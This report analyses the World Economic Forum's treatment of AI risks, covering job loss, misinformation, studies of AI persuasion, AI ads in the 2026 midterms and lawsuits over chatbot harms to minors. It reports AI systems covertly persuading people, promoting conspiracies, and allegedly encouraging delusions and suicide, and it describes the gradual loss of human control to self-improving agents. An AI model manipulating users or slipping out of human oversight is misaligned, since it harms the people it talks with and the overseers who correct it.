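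### "AI at large": the 2026 edition

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum returned to its 2024 theme in a section called "AI at large", citing two years of rapid developments in AI. The section focuses on jobs, people's sense of purpose, and war, with less emphasis than before on the concentration of the AI industry.

It cites two very different estimates about jobs. The first is that the world will gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net increase of 78 million. The second is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment there to between 10% and 20%. Both could turn out to be right, since the second estimate covers only one kind of job in one country.

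In the Forum's worst case, productivity and unemployment rise together. Owners of capital and highly skilled workers do well while everyone else falls behind, a pattern known as a K-shaped economy. People who lose their income spend less, which could cause a downturn, and governments with large debts have little money to help. The Forum expects worse political consequences if managers and professionals lose their jobs, because these workers have more political influence and expect more security.

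A universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone, could replace some of the lost wages. The Forum doubts it would replace the identity and purpose people get from work. It cites evidence that unemployment is associated with a low-to-moderate increase in the risk of mental health problems, even in welfare states. But that evidence comes from societies where most people who want a job have one, and being out of work might feel quite different if it were common.

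The biggest change from the 2024 edition is the attention to loss of control, which the World Economic Forum now calls "the ultimate threat to societies". In its view, people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI agents take over one task after another, even without a sudden leap in what AI can do. Companies that use AI agents to develop better AI agents might also stop understanding how their systems work, and progress could become too fast for regulators to follow. The 2024 edition mentioned self-improving models but didn't explain how they might lead to trouble.

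The passages on war are closer to those of 2024. Crises that used to develop over hours or days could escalate in seconds, for example if an early-warning system misread a missile test and the other side's AI responded to the resulting alert. Keeping people involved in decisions only partly solves this, because they may trust the AI too much or be deceived by fabricated orders. Biological weapons, the main AI-related danger in the 2025 ten-year chapter, are mentioned only briefly, as one of several things that small groups might use AI to develop.

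Most of the remedies are about work: retraining, social protection and closer monitoring of the labour market. For AI safety, the Forum proposes common minimum standards, especially for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, and says these would need cooperation similar to that on nuclear or biological weapons. It doesn't say what the standards should require, or how they would stop the gradual loss of control that it considers the ultimate threat.

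### Why AI had no section in the 2025 ten-year chapter

The simplest explanation is that the Forum rotates its themes. It describes its in-depth sections as covering "selected risk themes", and the 2025 ten-year chapter repeated none of the four from 2024, which were climate tipping points, AI, human development and organised crime. Of the top ten risks on the ten-year list, only pollution, in tenth place, got a section, so the top two, extreme weather and biodiversity loss, were left out as well. In Chapter 1, the Forum also directs readers to its discussion of AI in Section 1.5, on technology and polarization, and in the biotechnology section. The return to AI in 2026 also fits this explanation.

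A less charitable reading is that the Forum left one of its top-ranked risks unexplained. The omission matters more for a risk as broad as AI than for extreme weather, whose effects most readers can imagine. The Chapter 2 passages that report AI's rank give no specific reason for it and don't refer back to "AI in charge". The closest thing to a reason is in the preface, where the Forum attributes the higher ten-year ranks of technological risks to the rapid pace of change in areas such as AI and biotechnology. But rapid change could just as easily have given AI a high two-year rank.

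Rotation probably explains the omission, but that doesn't help someone who reads only the 2025 edition. A sentence pointing to the previous year's section would have solved most of the problem. The 2025 report also didn't repeat the Forum's 2024 list of what respondents feared from AI, so readers can't tell whether the same rank reflected the same fears. They could easily conclude that the main long-term worry about AI is engineered viruses, which the 2024 list didn't mention.

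## Misinformation, algorithmic bias, surveillance and online harms

The World Economic Forum relies on Section 1.5, "Technology and polarization", to explain the risks of misinformation and surveillance, but it wrote that section for the two years to 2027. The section also covers algorithmic bias, meaning unfair decisions by software. The survey has no separate item for bias, so respondents who worry about it probably counted it under AI. The Forum doesn't say which parts of the argument it expects to hold until 2035.

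### From cheap content to surveillance

In Section 1.5, the Forum argues that generative AI makes text, images, voice and video cheaper to produce, so more false content circulates and people find it harder to tell from the truth. People then trust information and institutions less, and societies polarize. Polarization makes biased algorithms more common and gives governments and companies more reason to watch people. It also distorts the news, which feeds back into earlier steps in this chain.

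The Forum supports the first step mainly by listing who can now automate disinformation campaigns: state agencies in some countries, activist groups, criminals and other individuals. AI models also produce false content by mistake. The Forum puts the possible audience at 5.5 billion people online but doesn't estimate how much false content AI has added.

The Forum's only evidence for the loss of trust is that just 40% of people across 47 countries said they trusted most news. A single figure can't show a decline, and the Forum doesn't show that AI contributed to the low trust. Low trust can also be justified, for example where the government controls the press. In the Executive Opinion Survey, misinformation was a top-five risk in 13 countries, and executives who chose it often chose polarization too. That fits the Forum's argument, but it doesn't show which of the two causes the other.

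The Forum gives familiar examples of algorithmic bias. A hiring model trained on the profiles of past candidates who all had the same gender, race or nationality may favor people like them. A model trained on citizens' past education spending could disadvantage minority groups that typically spent less. Racial bias can also be a concern in predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime, especially if no human takes part in the decision.

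None of these examples depends on misinformation or polarization. A hiring model trained on unrepresentative data would be biased even in a country with little polarization. Bias against people's political identity is more closely tied to polarization, and the Forum thinks it could become more prominent by 2027. Polarization could motivate someone to deliberately use an algorithm to keep supporters of a rival party out of public-sector jobs, or to deny them public or financial services. Software can increasingly infer people's political views from what they do online, even if they would rather keep those views private. The Forum doesn't name a case where this kind of discrimination has happened, but the warning may matter more for 2035 than for 2027, because governments are likely to automate more decisions by 2035.

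On surveillance, the World Economic Forum points out that governments now rely on technology companies for services such as taxation and voter registration, and that these companies often have better access to citizens' data than governments do. More computing power makes it easier for both to monitor people. With good legal safeguards, analyzing the same data can also improve public services.

The Forum suggests that polarization could drive more surveillance but gives no example. In Section 1.3, on armed conflict, it gives national security as a different motive, which seems at least as plausible. In the Executive Opinion Survey, concern about surveillance is highest in Eastern Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Central Asia. The survey is a poor guide to where surveillance is worst, because executives who live under heavy surveillance may be reluctant to name it in a questionnaire.

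### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier had already disputed the first step of this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false content was abundant before generative AI, and that most people saw little of it because they got their news from mainstream sources. The small minority who looked for it already had plenty, so a larger supply would change little. Better fakes wouldn't matter much either, since a real photograph with a false caption is often enough to mislead people. They also expected little effect from tailoring messages to individuals, because there was only weak evidence that this makes messages more persuasive.

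That case was mostly about content people read or watch. Chatbots can also hold a conversation, and one of the three researchers now considers their persuasive power real. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization had little effect in that study, which is consistent with the 2023 paper.

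Simon still doubts that AI will change many minds, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. As evidence, Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaign methods, once the price of reaching people is included. So even if AI makes content almost free, persuading a voter becomes only 25% to 52% cheaper.

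#### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

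| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap without closing it. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

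The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which is worrying for misinformation. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p. Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

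*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's effect on false beliefs more directly than studies of policy persuasion do. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them, so the danger depends a good deal on what developers allow.

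#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

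Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the smaller effect would be about ±0.09 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views, so the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. The figures don't show whether people resisted the arguments or rarely brought the topic up.

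Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. This seems right for most users and most topics. A one-point effect across millions of a popular chatbot's users could still decide a close election, but only the company running the chatbot, or someone who had tampered with it, could bring that about.

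These experiments test only part of the Forum's argument. False content could also do harm by making people doubt everything, including what is true, without moving anyone towards a particular view. Measuring that would require tracking trust over several years.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested AI political ads outside the laboratory. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found that campaigns had run at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September. The project's count reached 220 in October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributes 90% of the ads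 to Republican-affiliated groups.

The growth looks less dramatic given its small base, since it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that total ad spending in the 2026 elections had passed $7 billion by late October, so AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of it.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes political ads that used AI for purposes ranging from replacing stock footage to fabricating a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Many of the ads weren't misinformation, but more than 70% of the videos didn't disclose that they used AI. No federal rules govern AI in political ads, as Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, and state laws vary.

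Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of this had a visible effect. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a small one, since AI ads were a small part of the campaign and many other things move polls and votes.

The results from campaign chatbots are more informative because they resemble the experiments. Some campaigns used AI to text with voters, drawing on approved material. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and sometimes try to change people's minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues,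 the average shift among all contacted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

In the key findings of the 2025 report, the World Economic Forum calls false content a leading way for foreign entities to affect how people intend to vote. Tadepalli is sceptical of this too. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations using its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and the better ones may be harder to find.

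Misinformation has topped the Forum's two-year list partly because of fears about elections, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that those fears were premature. That evidence is less useful for predicting 2035, because people may by then routinely ask chatbots for political advice. The limit on attention would matter much less if voters started the conversations themselves.

### The Forum's remedies

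The World Economic Forum recommends regular training for developers, data scientists and policymakers in how to reduce bias. They can correct the data before training a model, adjust how the model is trained, or correct its output afterwards. The Forum says these techniques work but people apply them inconsistently. Teaching people these techniques could help with accidental bias, as in the hiring example, but it would not stop an official who wants an algorithm to discriminate against political opponents.

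The second remedy is digital literacy. Respondents to the Global Risks Perception Survey thought that public awareness and education had more long-term potential against misinformation and polarization than against any other risk. The Forum proposes teaching people about privacy settings, phishing and how algorithms shape what they see. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some support for the general idea, finding that even a small amount of teaching helps. But much of the Forum's list is about account security measures such as two-factor authentication, which won't help people recognise misleading arguments.

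The Forum also wants companies to label AI-generated content, and it mentions watermarks and records of where content came from. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels on conversations about 60 UK policy positions. Telling people they were talking to an AI did little, while telling them it was trying to persuade them reduced its influence on all 60. This suggests that the Forum would do better to ask companies to disclose the AI's purpose. Foreign agents and others who want to deceive people wouldn't use either label.

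The Forum proposes supervisory boards and AI councils that include technologists, ethicists and lawyers. These bodies would review a company's AI products, identify risks and check compliance with internal and external rules. The Forum doesn't say who would appoint their members or whether they could block a product's release.

### Online harms and chatbots

Section 1.5 mentions online harms in one sentence, which refers to a network diagram where respondents' answers link them to misinformation, polarization, and censorship and surveillance. Apart from the definition in the appendix, the Forum doesn't explain what the harms are, who suffers them or how AI might make them worse. Respondents weren't very concerned about online harms, at least in the immediate future. The category came 29th of 33 when they chose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2025.

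Since then, some of the most serious allegations against AI companies have been about the mental health of children and teenagers. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups, and the courts have not yet ruled.

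Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy two days before the states sued OpenAI. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026). The bankruptcy also raised a privacy problem because the company could sell users' private conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

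It isn't clear whether the Forum's definition of online harms covers any of this. A chatbot's replies could count as digital behaviour, but the definition's examples, such as bullying, all involve one person harming another. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, there may be no person doing the harm, only a company that failed to prevent it.

The AI item fits better because it includes unintended harm to individuals. Bad medical advice fits it even more clearly, because the damage may be purely physical.

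Section 1.5 has no obvious place for these harms either. It deals with content that spreads through a society and divides it, whereas a conversation with a companion chatbot is private and can go badly wrong without anyone else seeing it. Labels wouldn't help much, as most users of a companion app already know they're talking to an AI. Age checks, limits on what a chatbot may discuss with a minor, and a way to bring in a human when someone talks about suicide would address the problem more directly, but the Forum proposes none of them in Section 1.5.
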